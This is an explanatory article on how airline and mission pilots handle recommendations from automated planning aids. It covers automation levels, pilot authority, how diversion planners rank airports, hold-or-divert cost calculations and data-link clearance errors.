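# How pilots accept, reject or delegate advice from automated planning aids

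## What is a cockpit planning aid, and who has the final say?

A cockpit planning aid is software that proposes or evaluates changes to a flight already under way. These can be changes to the route, altitude, destination or, in military and police flying, the mission itself. Some aids only work out the consequences of options that the pilot enters. Others generate their own options, and some recommend one. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have spent several decades examining how pilots respond to the advice.

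In an invented but ordinary example, an airliner with two pilots is on a domestic route in the United States, an hour from its destination, when a line of thunderstorms closes across its path. The planning aid recommends a route round the northern end of the line, which it calculates will add eleven minutes and leave enough fuel. The crew agree, get permission and fly it. Forty minutes later, another storm reaches the destination airport. The aid now offers two options. The crew can hold, which means circling in a set area until the weather passes (military and police crews usually call this an orbit), or they can break off the arrival and divert, which means landing somewhere else. Holding preserves the chance of landing at the destination, but it burns fuel that a later diversion would need.

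The aid does not fly either plan. Once the crew have settled on a route, they enter it into the flight management system, the onboard computer that stores the route and guides the autopilot along it. In *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, a review for NASA, Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017) class an autopilot as control automation, as distinct from information automation, which calculates, manages and presents information for the crew. They add that information automation may also make some decisions and carry out some actions, so the two categories overlap.

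An alert, by contrast, warns of a hazard and, at most, attaches a set response to it. Mosier and colleagues describe Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 whose engine burst after take-off from Singapore in November 2010. For more than 90 minutes, the crew worked through many alerts on the aircraft's monitoring display, each with its own actions. The display's instructions often repeated steps the crew had already done, while a fuel leak made the aircraft increasingly unbalanced. The crew eventually stopped working through the alerts, asked what still worked, and used that to plan the landing. The display could detect faults but could not weigh them together, as a planning aid is supposed to do.

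### What the controller, the dispatcher and the pilot each decide

The northern route is only a request until an air traffic controller approves it. *Annex 2*, which contains the rules of the air that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets for its member states, defines a clearance as a control unit's authorisation for an aircraft to proceed on stated conditions. (Terrain clearance, which an aid for low-level flight may also propose changing, means height above the ground.) The controller has to keep aircraft apart and traffic moving, so a route that is excellent for this flight may be unavailable because of another flight.

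In the US, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions* says when a pilot may deviate from an air traffic control (ATC) clearance: after obtaining an amended one, in an emergency, or in response to a resolution advisory, the instruction to climb or descend that a collision-avoidance system gives when another aircraft comes too close. A pilot who deviates to follow a resolution advisory tells the controller as soon as possible afterwards. This exception does not cover advice from a planning aid. If the crew turn north without clearance because the software recommended it, they have broken the rule unless there is an emergency.

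Controllers can also benefit from the paths a planning aid produces. Fernandes, Kaler and colleagues (2017), in *Management by Trajectory Trade Study of Roles and Responsibilities*, another report for NASA, describe a pilot who looks out of the window, sees weather that does not appear on the ground radar, and asks to deviate round it. Controllers usually have a plan for when the aircraft will rejoin its route, but they do not routinely tell the pilot or enter the plan in their computers, so the ground software has to predict the return without it. The report proposes that the pilot request a complete path, including the return, which a planning aid could produce.

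The dispatcher works for the airline, on the ground, and plans the flight before following its progress. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility for dispatch release* requires both pilot and dispatcher to sign the release for a scheduled flight, and to sign only if both believe that it can be made safely. For domestic flights, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) makes the two jointly responsible for planning before departure. After take-off the dispatcher monitors the flight, passes on safety information, and cancels or redispatches it if either of them thinks it cannot go on safely as planned. (The sections on operational control and emergencies still stood under the same titles in July 2026, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight Operations*.)

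The dispatcher has a say in the choice between holding and diverting. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Continuing flight in unsafe conditions*, a pilot may not continue towards an airport if either the pilot or the dispatcher thinks the flight cannot finish safely there. The pilot may still continue if they judge that there is no safer procedure, but this counts as an emergency. US accident investigators were worried about pressure to continue, and recommended that the FAA, the US aviation regulator, tell airlines not to suggest continued flight for the sake of the schedule. An FAA advisory circular records this recommendation.

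Dispatchers see more of the traffic system than a crew can, but Fernandes and colleagues found that dispatchers' tools were mostly built for planning before departure. They also note that consulting a dispatcher can lengthen the time a crew needs to accept a clearance. An aid designed around instant answers from the cockpit leaves no time for that consultation.

### The pilot's possible answers

Faced with the northern route, the pilot can accept it, and the proposal goes to the controller. The pilot can modify it, perhaps by keeping the general path and moving it ten miles further from the storm. Refusing it leaves the existing plan in force, or leaves the crew to devise another. Deferring puts off the answer until, say, the next radar picture. Finally, the pilot can delegate: hand the machine a task, with limits, to carry out without approval of each step. An instruction to keep adjusting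 the route round the weather, so long as the fuel on arrival stays above a stated figure, would be a delegation. (Crews have a narrower set of replies when a controller sends a clearance by data link, the text channel between ground and cockpit: they can accept, refuse or defer.)

If the pilot doesn't answer, what happens next depends on the aid's design. Under management by consent, the aid acts only after the pilot agrees, while under management by exception, it acts unless the pilot stops it. Suppose the aid recommends diverting to another airport, but the crew are busy with the radio and weather radar and don't respond for a minute. Under management by consent, the aircraft stays on its original course, which may be wasteful or even dangerous if fuel is short. Under management by exception, it starts to divert, though the crew may never have decided to. Neither design is safer in general.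 The choice depends on whether it would be worse to delay a good plan or to carry out a bad one that nobody has checked.

### Levels and stages of automation

Consent and exception are neighbouring steps on a scale that most of this research uses. The scale goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people control underwater vehicles remotely. The table uses Sheridan's 1992 wording of the ten levels, as Mosier and colleagues reproduce it. The right-hand column applies each level to the storm reroute and leaves out the controller's part.

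| Level | What the computer does | In the storm reroute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the human makes all decisions | The crew work out a route themselves |
| 2 | Offers all the alternatives | The aid displays every flyable route |
| 3 | Offers some alternatives | It displays three |
| 4 | Offers one alternative | It displays the northern route only |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | It loads the route when the pilot accepts |
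| 6 | Carries it out unless the human vetoes in time | It loads the route after 30 seconds unless the pilot cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the human | The aircraft turns, then a message appears |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human if asked | The aircraft turns; the crew must query it |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human if the computer so chooses | The aircraft turns; a message may or may not appear |
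| 10 | Decides and acts autonomously | The aircraft turns, and the crew have no part in it |

Level 5 is management by consent and level 6 is management by exception. The scale is useful, but it combines several different measures. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the aid presents, levels 5 and 6 in what the pilot must do for the plan to go ahead or stop, and levels 7 to 9 only in what the pilot finds out afterwards. An aid that displays three routes and recommends one, a common design, falls between levels 3 and 4.

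Other scales do not match this one level for level. Endsley and Kaber published their own ten levels in 1999, and Mosier and colleagues point out that Sheridan's level 3 resembles Endsley and Kaber's level 7, because the two scales make their fine distinctions in different places. Endsley and Kaber also tested their scale on a task in which people tracked moving targets, assessed the situation, chose an action and carried it out. People did best when they took part in assessing the situation and generating options, and the computer helped only with carrying out the action. Automated guidance on which option to choose hindered them or led them to second-guess their own judgment. The result is weaker support for keeping automation low than researchers often suggest when they cite it, because, as the NASA review observes, the scale did not vary how much help people got in gathering and analysing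 information. That help is a good part of what a planning aid provides.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions that a machine might take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. A designer can set the level of automation for each. On the example flight, acquiring means collecting radar images, winds and fuel readings. Analysing means predicting where the storm will be and how much fuel each route leaves. Selecting means ranking the routes and perhaps recommending one, and implementing means loading the chosen route and flying it. Alerts belong mainly to the first of these functions, autopilots mainly to the last, and planning aids mostly to the two in between.

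The four stages distinguish designs that the single scale does not separate clearly. For the decision about holding, an aid could do all the gathering and analysing, show the fuel that would remain after ten, twenty and thirty minutes of circling, and recommend nothing. Another could print "divert" and show no figures. The second takes over more of the pilot's decision, though neither operates the controls. In Mosier and colleagues' terms, the second has a higher degree of automation because it automates a later stage and does so more fully. They report that a higher degree tends to lower workload and speed up the response, but makes the consequences more serious when the automation is wrong.

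Critics, including the US Defense Science Board in 2012, object that all such schemes divide up the work between person and machine and neglect how the two might do it together. The objection has some merit here, because when a pilot drags the proposed route ten miles north and the aid recalculates the fuel, it is hard to say which of them selected the result. The schemes remain useful as vocabulary, and regulators still classify systems in similar ways, as EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, does with its categories of AI system.

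### Final authority, and who answers for the outcome

The pilot in command remains in charge when using a planning aid. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes that pilot directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and the final authority on it. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may depart from the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires, but must send a written report if the regulator asks for one.

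ICAO states the same principle in slightly different terms: the pilot in command has final authority over the disposition of the aircraft and may depart from the rules of the air where safety makes it absolutely necessary. The pilot is responsible for following those rules "whether manipulating the controls or not", which includes when the autopilot or a co-pilot is flying. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012) repeats ICAO's sentence on final authority word for word.

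On an ordinary day, the pilot's final authority has limits. The pilot may turn down any recommendation from the aid, but changing the route still requires a clearance, and the dispatcher may object to continuing to a doubtful airport. In an emergency, the pilot may take whatever action seems necessary. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a dispatcher who learns of an in-flight emergency that requires an immediate decision must advise the pilot, find out what the pilot has decided and have the decision recorded. The dispatcher may declare the emergency and act alone only if they cannot reach the pilot. These provisions divide decisions among people and give a software recommendation no legal weight of its own.

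Authority is the power to decide or act, while responsibility means being answerable for the outcome, whoever or whatever acted. The US rule gives the pilot both, but they can be separated. In supplemental operations (broadly, charter flights), the airline's director of operations may delegate the functions of starting, continuing, diverting and ending a flight, but not the responsibility for them. Fernandes and colleagues apply the same thinking to machines. Automation, they write, is "never a responsible stakeholder", and where software does most of a job, the person it supports will probably have to answer for the result.

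That is fair only if the person can do something about the result. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight of AI systems, that to step in, a person needs the understanding to recognise that action is needed and the control to carry it out. They warn that bad design can leave people responsible for preventing harm without any real power to prevent it. A crew told only to "divert", with thirty seconds to reply and no fuel figures, keep their full legal authority but have very little to base a decision on.

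## How does an aid rank options such as holding, diverting or aborting?

Before an aid suggests diverting, it reads the state of the aircraft, the weather, the fuel and the airports. It then generates options, drops those that break a hard limit, scores the rest and ranks them. Designers have made different choices at each step, and a crew that knows roughly what those choices were can tell when to check the top option more closely.

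### From raw data to a shortlist

In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues describe NASA's Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, which ranks diversion airports using the airports' recorded broadcasts, weather reports, satellite position, terrain, the aircraft's condition and each runway's characteristics. A full description of the situation would also include passengers' connections, crew availability and other aircraft whose paths might cross this one, according to Smith, McCoy and colleagues in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*. They say it also needs measures of how uncertain the weather forecast is, as well as the forecast's best guess.

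Airliners already carry a simple ranking tool. In *Development and Evaluation of an Automated Path Planning Aid*, Watts, Christmann and colleagues describe a page in the Boeing 777's flight management system that shows four diversion airports at a time, in order of arrival time, with the fuel that would remain at each. The system's list of nearest airports includes only those where the aircraft could land normally. It would leave out a runway too short for the normal safety margins, even though a crew with a serious fire might accept one. The system also cannot allow for damage that changes how the aircraft flies, so it may offer a route that the aircraft can no longer follow.

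More advanced aids also generate a route to each airport. The NASA planners described below do this with a standard search method called A* (pronounced "A star"), which builds paths outward from the aircraft. For each path, it adds the cost so far to an estimate of the remaining cost. It always extends the path with the lowest total, so it spends little time on routes that start badly.

The aid then filters out options that break a limit. Some limits are physical, such as needing enough fuel for the flight and a runway long enough to stop on. Smith and colleagues point out that other limits are soft. Over the continental United States, 33,000 feet was an eastbound-only altitude, but a controller might let a westbound flight use it if no traffic was coming the other way. If designers treat a soft limit as hard, the aid discards an option that the crew could have had by asking the controller.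 Treating a hard limit as soft is worse, because a dangerous option can then stay on the list and rank first on its other merits.

### Scoring what is left

The usual way to order the surviving options is a weighted sum:

S = Σ wᵢsᵢ

The aid gives each option a subscore, sᵢ, on each criterion, such as runway length or fuel on arrival. It multiplies each subscore by the criterion's weight, wᵢ, adds up the results and ranks the option with the highest total first. In the aid that Watts and colleagues designed, subscores range from zero to one, and a higher number means a better fit.

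In a plain weighted sum, a large surplus on one criterion can offset a shortfall on another. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, reduced this problem in a diversion aid they built for simulator tests. Each subscore follows a bent line, so missing a criterion lowers the score more than exceeding it raises it.

Suppose that a crew wants 2,000 kilograms of fuel on arrival and 2,000 metres of runway, and that both criteria have equal weight. Diverting to airport A would leave 500 kilograms more fuel than that, but its runway is 300 metres shorter than wanted. Airport B meets both criteria exactly. If every 100 kilograms or metres of surplus adds one point and every 100 of shortfall subtracts one, A scores 5 − 3 = 2 and beats B, which scores zero. If every 100 of shortfall subtracts three points instead, A scores 5 − 9 = −4 and B wins. Even with the heavier penalty,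 a large enough fuel surplus would still put A first, so the filter has to remove any airport whose runway is truly too short.

The criteria also depend on what has gone wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' aid, a crosswind of 16 knots may go unflagged on a normal flight but count as critical after an engine failure. The pilot selects the type of emergency, the aid loads the matching criteria, and the pilot can edit them. The researchers tuned the scoring function by hand, without machine learning, but still found that having so many criteria made it hard to work out why a particular airport ranked first.

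Weights are harder to justify than subscores. Smith and colleagues list safety, fuel, time and passenger comfort as important goals, but say it is unclear how human planners trade one against another. Pilots in a survey used by Watts and colleagues put the time needed to reach the airport first, and also considered weather, runway length and distance important. In their own experiment, Watts and colleagues avoided the problem by hard-coding the scores from one expert's opinion.

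### Diverter

Lockheed built Diverter for NASA in the late 1980s. Sexton, Bayles and colleagues (1989), in *"Diverter" AI Based Decision Aid*, demonstrated it on a flight from Los Angeles to Colorado Springs as a storm developed over the destination. Diverter lists airfields within a nominal 200 miles, taking account of runway length, weather and the condition of the aircraft. It orders them by distance, then ranks them again by weighted attributes. These include safety, fuel and what the airline needs after landing, such as parking space, stairs that fit the aircraft, a relief crew and hotel rooms.

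Once the pilot has chosen an airfield, Diverter searches for a route along the segments between published navigation points. It gives each segment a penalty based on its length, its altitude, nearby terrain and the state of the aircraft. A segment at an altitude the aircraft cannot use gets a very high penalty, which in practice excludes it. The pilot can compare two airfields side by side before accepting one.

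The prototype's starting assumption was that the flight had to divert. *Inflight Replanning for Diversions*, Palmer's NASA summary of the project, counts holding as one type of diversion, but the demonstration did not compare holding with leaving. The prototype also could not explain its routes, such as why it had not chosen the direct one, because its search returned the best-scoring path without recording why it had rejected other segments.

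Sexton and colleagues took their weights from interviews with pilots and controllers and from manuals and regulations. Palmer planned to test how much the advice would change if the weights changed, or if the data were wrong or incomplete. If a small change in one weight swaps the top two airports, any scoring aid should present them as a tie.

### The Emergency Landing Planner

Twenty years later, NASA researchers worked on the narrower problem of where to land a seriously damaged airliner. In *An Emergency Landing Planner for Damaged Aircraft*, Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with an estimate of expected deaths, including people on the ground. This gives every factor the same unit, so nobody has to decide how many metres of runway are worth a mile of distance.

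The planner treats terrain as a hard obstacle. Weather, restricted airspace and built-up areas are soft obstacles, which the aircraft may cross at increased risk. For each leg of a route, it starts with the probability of keeping control over one nautical mile and raises it to the power of the distance:

P(leg) = P(stable)ᴰ

For each mile, the planner multiplies the probability of success by 0.9ˢ, where S is the severity of the weather, from 1 (light) to 5 (extreme). Extreme weather alone reduces the probability to about 0.59 after one mile and about 0.005 after ten. The planner also multiplies by 0.99 per mile to account for the chance that the damage gets worse, which alone reduces the probability to about 0.61 over 50 miles. Turns reduce it further. The planner then subtracts the final probability from one and multiplies the result by the number of people on board to get the expected deaths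 en route.

Approach and landing have their own factors:

- **Cloud.** The factor is 1 when the cloud base is at least 1,000 feet above the decision altitude, the point at which a pilot who cannot see the runway must climb away. It falls in a straight line to zero at the decision altitude itself.
- **Runway.** The aircraft needs about 40 feet of runway for each knot of speed over the ground at touchdown. At 150 knots into a 20-knot headwind, that is 5,200 feet, so a 4,000-foot runway gets a factor of about 0.77.
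- **People below.** The planner adds the population of a tenth of a square mile under the approach path to the number on board. Flying over a city counts heavily against an airport only if control or weather is poor.
- **Rescue services.** Where an airport has none, the planner squares the probability of a successful landing, so 0.9 becomes 0.81.

Meuleau and colleagues wanted these numbers as a rough way to rank alternatives and did not intend to display them. They are not realistic odds. Transport aircraft do not lose control four times in ten over 50 miles, and Meuleau and colleagues say that their weather figure may prove too low. For ranking, the numbers only have to favour short routes, few turns and clear air.

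In one test over Arizona, the planner ranked a route round a line of thunderstorms to a runway at Flagstaff first. The opposite end of the same runway was closer and had a better wind, but the aircraft would have had to fly through the storms to reach it. When the researchers reduced the aircraft's range so that it could no longer take the route round the storms, the planner ranked the runways at Winslow first.

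The route search had changed by the time NASA tested the planner with airline crews in a full-motion simulator. *The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment* (Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues, 2011) describes a network of 1,000 points, each linked to its 100 nearest neighbours. The planner searches this network and produces a ranked list in under six seconds, fast enough to refresh as the aircraft moves. It then searches again close to the chosen path, because the first search tends to give winding routes. The cockpit display lists up to five options per page, with short codes for the main risks of each.

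The simulator sessions also showed that the risk model left out rough ground near the approach path, which the pilots clearly took into account, and gave too little weight to a fast touchdown, which can burst tyres. The planner included only recognised airports, although Meuleau and colleagues saw no fundamental reason to exclude fields or highways when every runway looked worse.

A deeper problem is that the planner treats its description of what the damaged aircraft can do as complete and unchanging. Meuleau and colleagues describe an aircraft whose damaged left wing is leaking fuel. At first, the aircraft tends to roll left because the wing has lost lift. As fuel drains, the wing becomes lighter, and eventually the aircraft tends to roll right. The better crosswind for landing therefore depends on how long the aircraft takes to reach the runway, and a planner that uses the current roll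 tendency may choose the wrong runway.

### The Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner

The third NASA planner extended this work to less desperate cases, such as weather diversions, medical emergencies and minor system failures. Its early version was for ground staff who followed many flights at once. The planner evaluates risk en route, on approach and on landing, along with fuel, distance and available services, and combines the results into one score.

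The weights depend on the event. When the operator selects "medical emergency", distance to a hospital and time to destination count most. In an example from Brandt and colleagues, the planner ranked Cheyenne above Denver for a sick passenger. Denver was closer to the aircraft, but Cheyenne had a trauma centre three nautical miles from its airport. An operator who thought landing quickly mattered most could raise the weight on arrival time and rerun the ranking.

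At first the planner displayed its scores as bare numbers. Slides of the same title by Brandt, Russell and colleagues report that pilots found these misleading, and that the team replaced them with categories in plain English. The slides also note that "Airlines hate diverts", but that the planner did not yet help avoid them and its ability to suggest alternatives was still limited. Studies such as Sadler, Battiste and colleagues' *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* examined pilots' trust in the planner.

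All three planners are therefore better for deciding where to go than whether to go now or later. That is reasonable for an aircraft on fire, but the crew of a healthy aircraft above a fogbound airport first needs to know whether to leave at all.

### Hold or divert: a worked example

Suppose fog has closed the destination. To compare holding with diverting, an aid needs a common unit, such as minutes of delay. Each outcome's score is the number of minutes of delay that the airline would consider equally bad. The score covers more than flying time. Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues (2002) say in *DOGMA*, a paper on an aid for dispatchers, that a diversion disrupts four linked airline schedules, including the aircraft schedule.

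Let diverting now cost 60. Holding costs 20 if the fog lifts, because the flight lands a little late. If it does not lift, the crew has to divert anyway after burning time and fuel, and the total is 90. Call the chance of lifting p. The expected cost of holding is

20p + 90(1 − p) = 90 − 70p

Holding is better when this is less than 60, which means when p is greater than 3/7, or about 0.43.

That calculation counts only the delay from a late diversion. The aircraft would also reach the other airport with less fuel and less margin for another problem. If the airline adds 50 for this, a failed hold costs 140. The expected cost of holding becomes 140 − 120p, and holding is better only when p exceeds 2/3.

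The table gives the expected cost of holding at several probabilities. Diverting at once costs 60 in every row.

| Chance that the fog lifts | Cost of holding, no fuel penalty | Cost of holding, 50 added for a late diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 69 (divert) | 104 (divert) |
| 0.5 | 55 (hold) | 80 (divert) |
| 0.6 | 48 (hold) | 68 (divert) |
| 0.7 | 41 (hold) | 56 (hold) |

Between 0.43 and 0.67, the advice depends entirely on the fuel penalty, so an airline that has never discussed the penalty is letting its software supplier set its diversion policy.

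The method also averages over good and bad outcomes, which suits an airline with thousands of flights better than a crew on a single flight. A captain may reasonably prefer a guaranteed cost of 60 to a gamble that averages 56 but could reach 140. An aid can allow for this by showing both outcomes along with the average.

### Why waiting has value, and why the value runs out

Holding is attractive partly because the crew can change their minds, whereas diverting is hard to reverse. A crew that holds for ten minutes can still divert, and will know more by then.

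Suppose a new weather report, due in ten minutes, will settle whether the fog is going to lift. If the fog will lift, the crew stays, and the total cost is 20. If it won't, they leave at once, and the ten-minute delay brings the total to 70. They still have enough fuel to avoid the late-diversion penalty. The expected cost is now 70 − 50p, so holding is better whenever p exceeds 0.2. At a probability of 0.3, the full hold cost 69 and was worse than diverting, but a ten-minute hold with a decisive report costs 55 and is better. Real reports are seldom decisive, so without a fuel penalty the threshold would fall between 0.2 and 0.43. If no new information is due, most of this advantage disappears.

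The value of waiting also falls as fuel burns. If F is the penalty for diverting late, the threshold is

p > (30 + F) / (70 + F)

The probability needed to justify holding is 3/7 with no penalty, 2/3 with a penalty of 50, and about 0.82 with a penalty of 150. Each circuit of the hold leaves less fuel for a diversion and may put another airport out of range, so the penalty F rises and the crew needs a better forecast to justify staying.

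At some point the penalty becomes a hard limit. Suppose an aircraft has 6,000 kilograms of fuel. It needs 2,600 to reach the other airport and land, 1,200 as a reserve and 600 as the crew's own margin. The remaining 1,600 kilograms allow it to hold for 40 minutes at 40 kilograms a minute. After that, the option to divert no longer passes the filter, and the crew must rely on landing at the fogbound airport.

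An aid should therefore show a latest decision time next to any recommendation to hold. Suppose it is 17:40 and the fuel will reach the limit at 18:20. Calling the dispatcher and getting a clearance may take five minutes, so the display should read 18:15. The aid also has to update this time as conditions change. If a stronger headwind adds 200 kilograms to the fuel needed to divert, the crew has five minutes less to decide, and if fog starts to form at the diversion airport, they may have to leave immediately.

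This deadline also changes the meaning of p, which becomes the chance that the fog lifts before 18:15. A forecast that gives an 80 per cent chance of clear weather by 19:00 might imply only a 40 per cent chance by 18:15, which is below even the lower threshold.

### Orbit or abort

An aircraft on a mission faces the same choice when it can either orbit or abort. For example, a police aircraft might be searching a valley for a missing walker when cloud covers the ground. If the crew aborts, another aircraft can take over later, which counts as a loss of 60 minutes. Orbiting loses 15 minutes if the cloud breaks and 75 if it doesn't, so it is worth doing when the chance of a break exceeds 0.25. A crew should accept worse odds when the mission is harder to replace. If there is no second aircraft, aborting might count as a loss of 100 minutes and a failed orbit as 115, which lowers the threshold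 to 0.15.

When a military aircraft circles under threat, its crew risks being seen or attacked whether or not the cloud breaks. Adding 30 to both outcomes in the first police example to reflect this exposure raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75. If 45 is added, no forecast can justify staying. A fuel penalty applies only if the wait fails, so a good enough forecast can always outweigh it until fuel reaches its hard limit. An aid that combines exposure and fuel into a single delay penalty will therefore get one of them wrong.

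Some decisions to abort can't wait for more information. In *An Expert System for Wind Shear Avoidance*, Stengel and Stratton set out to develop an adviser for wind shear, a sudden change in wind that can reduce an aircraft's lift near the ground. It was to estimate the likelihood of meeting wind shear, then decide whether to abandon the take-off, break off the landing or carry on. During a take-off run, the chance to stop safely passes within seconds, so designers have to set the threshold for aborting beforehand. Even a well-chosen threshold helps only if the crew acts on it, and crews sometimes continue when they should abort.

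### Forecasts treated as facts, and factors the aid lacks

Suppose the forecast gives a 60 per cent chance that the fog will lift, but the aid stores only the most likely outcome, "fog lifts". It then compares a loss of 20 minutes for holding with 60 for diverting, and recommends holding. With the fuel penalty included, the correct expected loss for holding is 68 minutes, eight more than for diverting. The crew sees a 40-minute advantage for holding, and the display doesn't show that the aid has ignored the chance that the fog will stay. Smith and colleagues' call for measures of uncertainty is therefore especially important for holding, because the whole decision depends on them.

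Displaying the threshold would help the crew judge the advice. Suppose the aid displays "Hold only if the chance of clearing by 18:15 is better than two in three". Another pilot may have just reported that the fog is getting thicker, and the crew can then consider whether the chance is still that high. If the aid displays only "hold", they have no figure to compare with the report.

An aid can rank options badly if its criteria omit a relevant factor, even when its forecasts are good. Zhang and colleagues deliberately built such a case into their simulator study. A power cut closes Hamburg while a flight from Egypt is about an hour away, and the aid recommends Hanover, the usual alternative, which has good ground transport to Hamburg. The aid's criteria do not include other diverting traffic, but every other flight bound for Hamburg also needs somewhere to land, and Hanover filled up in the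 real event behind the scenario. Four airline pilots who discussed the scenario beforehand raised this problem without prompting and considered Berlin, Dresden and Leipzig valid choices instead.

In another of their scenarios, a passenger has a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The aid recommends Casablanca, the closest airport. The same four pilots said they would go to Faro or back to Tenerife, whichever was faster, because they expected better treatment in Europe and an easier onward flight. This case is less clear-cut than Hanover, because the pilots might be wrong about the treatment, and for a heart attack the extra minutes might matter more. The aid's ranking cannot settle this, since it includes neither consideration.

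Designers can add factors as they discover them. Tekaslan and Atkins (2026), for example, introduced an emergency landing planner that models the complexity of the surrounding airspace. But no list of factors will be complete, so crews also need to know what an aid leaves out. Zhang and colleagues told their pilots that the aid considered only what was in its table of airports. A pilot who remembers this when considering Hanover has a reason to check where other aircraft are going.

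## What does accepting a proposed clearance change involve?

A crew that likes the aid's northern route round the storms still has to get it cleared and then turn it into a path that the autopilot will follow. Suppose they ask for the route and the controller sends back a version of it by controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC). A chime sounds when the message appears. Before the aircraft turns, the crew must read the message, check it, reply, load it into the flight management system, compare the loaded route with the message and execute the route. Then they watch what the aircraft does. US operators draw their own procedures for these steps from guides such as L3Harris' *NAS Data Communications Guide* (2026).

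An FAA-sponsored review by Cardosi and Lennertz (2022), *Flightcrew Human Factors in Message Complexity and Clearance Negotiation*, shows where crews go wrong. It draws on more than 4,000 official occurrence reports and 85 voluntary pilot reports. Many errors go unreported, so we can't tell from either collection how often crews make a given mistake, but the pilots' accounts in particular are good evidence of how the mistakes happen.

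### From reading the message to flying it

On the radio, both pilots hear a clearance at the same time and each interprets it. A text message stays on the screen, which helps, but if one pilot reads it aloud, the other tends to see what they have just heard. Cardosi and Lennertz (2017), in *Flight Deck Human Factors Issues for National Airspace System (NAS) En Route*, therefore recommend that both pilots read the message silently and then confer. In one case from the later review, a first officer read "except turn left" aloud as "expect", and the captain then looked at the message and agreed with the first officer's reading. When the same researchers compared the procedures of seven airlines in 2015, only one required silent reading.

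Pilots also tend to misread a clearance as the one they requested. One crew at 37,000 feet requested 39,000, received a clearance to 38,000, and climbed to 39,000. The most common error that Cardosi and Lennertz tied to particular messages involves a climb with a delayed start. At 22:55, a crew accepted an instruction to stay at 35,000 feet, start climbing at 23:20 and reach 36,000 feet by 23:30. Two minutes later, they reported level at 36,000. Controllers send "climb to reach this level by this time" 43 times as often as "at this time, climb", and crews are used to acting on the more common instruction as soon as they see it. When a message contains both, they overlook the start time.

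Long messages make this worse. The review cites a survey of Boeing 747-400 pilots in which 62 of the 305 who had received clearances with several parts had overlooked a part at least once.

Next, the crew check whether they can do what the message requires. One crew accepted a climb to 39,000 feet by a certain position, thinking they had about six minutes. The captain later worked out that the tailwind had left them little more than one minute, and concluded that they should have refused. Another crew accepted a reroute into airspace without radar, then learned from their company that they were not allowed to take such a route. On the storm flight, the aid calculated fuel for the route it proposed. If the controller's version turns back towards the destination 40 miles later, the crew should recalculate the fuel before replying.

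The crew then accept, refuse or defer by sending WILCO ("will comply"), UNABLE or STANDBY. Sometimes they forget to reply. CHIRP's *Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC) growing pains* reprints a report from a crew who told a controller that they had received an instruction to cross a point at 11,000 feet. Their message log showed that they had never acknowledged it and had missed a separate message sending them direct to the same point.

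Crews can also mistake a question for a clearance. A controller asked one crew when they could accept 39,000 feet. The crew replied that they could do it now and climbed before the controller had cleared them.

Many route clearances come with a LOAD prompt, which copies the route into the flight management system as a draft. This avoids typing errors, such as one that sent an aircraft towards a point 30 nautical miles (half a degree of latitude) north of the point in its clearance. But the prompt may load only part of the message. After loading a revised route before take-off, US crews have to re-enter the departure procedure (the published path out of the airport) by hand, even if it has not changed. The FAA issued a safety alert about this in August 2023, according to AIN's *Pilot Errors Prompt FAA Alert on CPDLC Procedures* (2023).

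OPSGROUP's *CPDLC Gotcha* describes a Boeing 777 crew who received a revised clearance while taxiing at New York, under pressure to get going. They misread it as an instruction to fly direct to the point YNKEE. Loading the clearance also removed their departure procedure, and soon after take-off controllers asked why they weren't following it. This misreading is easy to make on some aircraft because the screen shows "cleared to" a point but leaves out the route. Crews on those aircraft can't read everything they are accepting until they load the route as a draft.

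Pilots can miss a change when comparing the draft with the message, because revised routes often differ from the old ones by a single digit. Two pilots over the Atlantic missed a change from 50 to 51 degrees north at two successive points, even though they had just reread their airline's procedures for oceanic clearances. Some displays also shorten the names of points to seven characters, which can hide a half-degree difference until the pilot expands the label.

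Controllers can ask a crew to send back the route they have loaded. This catches many mismatches, but only if the crew load the new route before replying. OPSGROUP's *NAT CPDLC Route Uplinks* (2026) explains that a crew who reply to "confirm assigned route" too early send the controller the old route. In January 2026, the FAA warned that crews were responding late to route messages. OPSGROUP summarises the FAA's advice as loading the new route, verifying it against the clearance and then confirming it.

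Executing makes the draft active. In one of the voluntary reports, a relief pilot pressed "load" and "execute" so quickly that the other pilot, who thought they were only acknowledging a routine message, never saw the new points.

The crew then have to monitor the result. One crew set a time marker so that they would reach 36,000 feet when required, but became absorbed in briefing the approach and missed it. Another crew loaded and executed a route without noticing that it left out two points. When the aircraft turned, they assumed something had gone wrong, steered back and rebuilt the old route. The controller had intended the turn to keep them clear of other traffic.

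### Agreeing to the goal and agreeing to the method

In that last case, the aircraft surprised the crew even though it did what the controller had asked and they had accepted. Accepting a change means agreeing both to a goal, such as passing north of the storms, and to whatever the flight management system will do to achieve it.

In *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, Olson and Sarter (1999) distinguish conflicts over the goal from conflicts over its implementation. A goal conflict lies in the instruction itself, which may break another restriction on the flight or be impossible, like an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or does the task in a way the pilot would not want.

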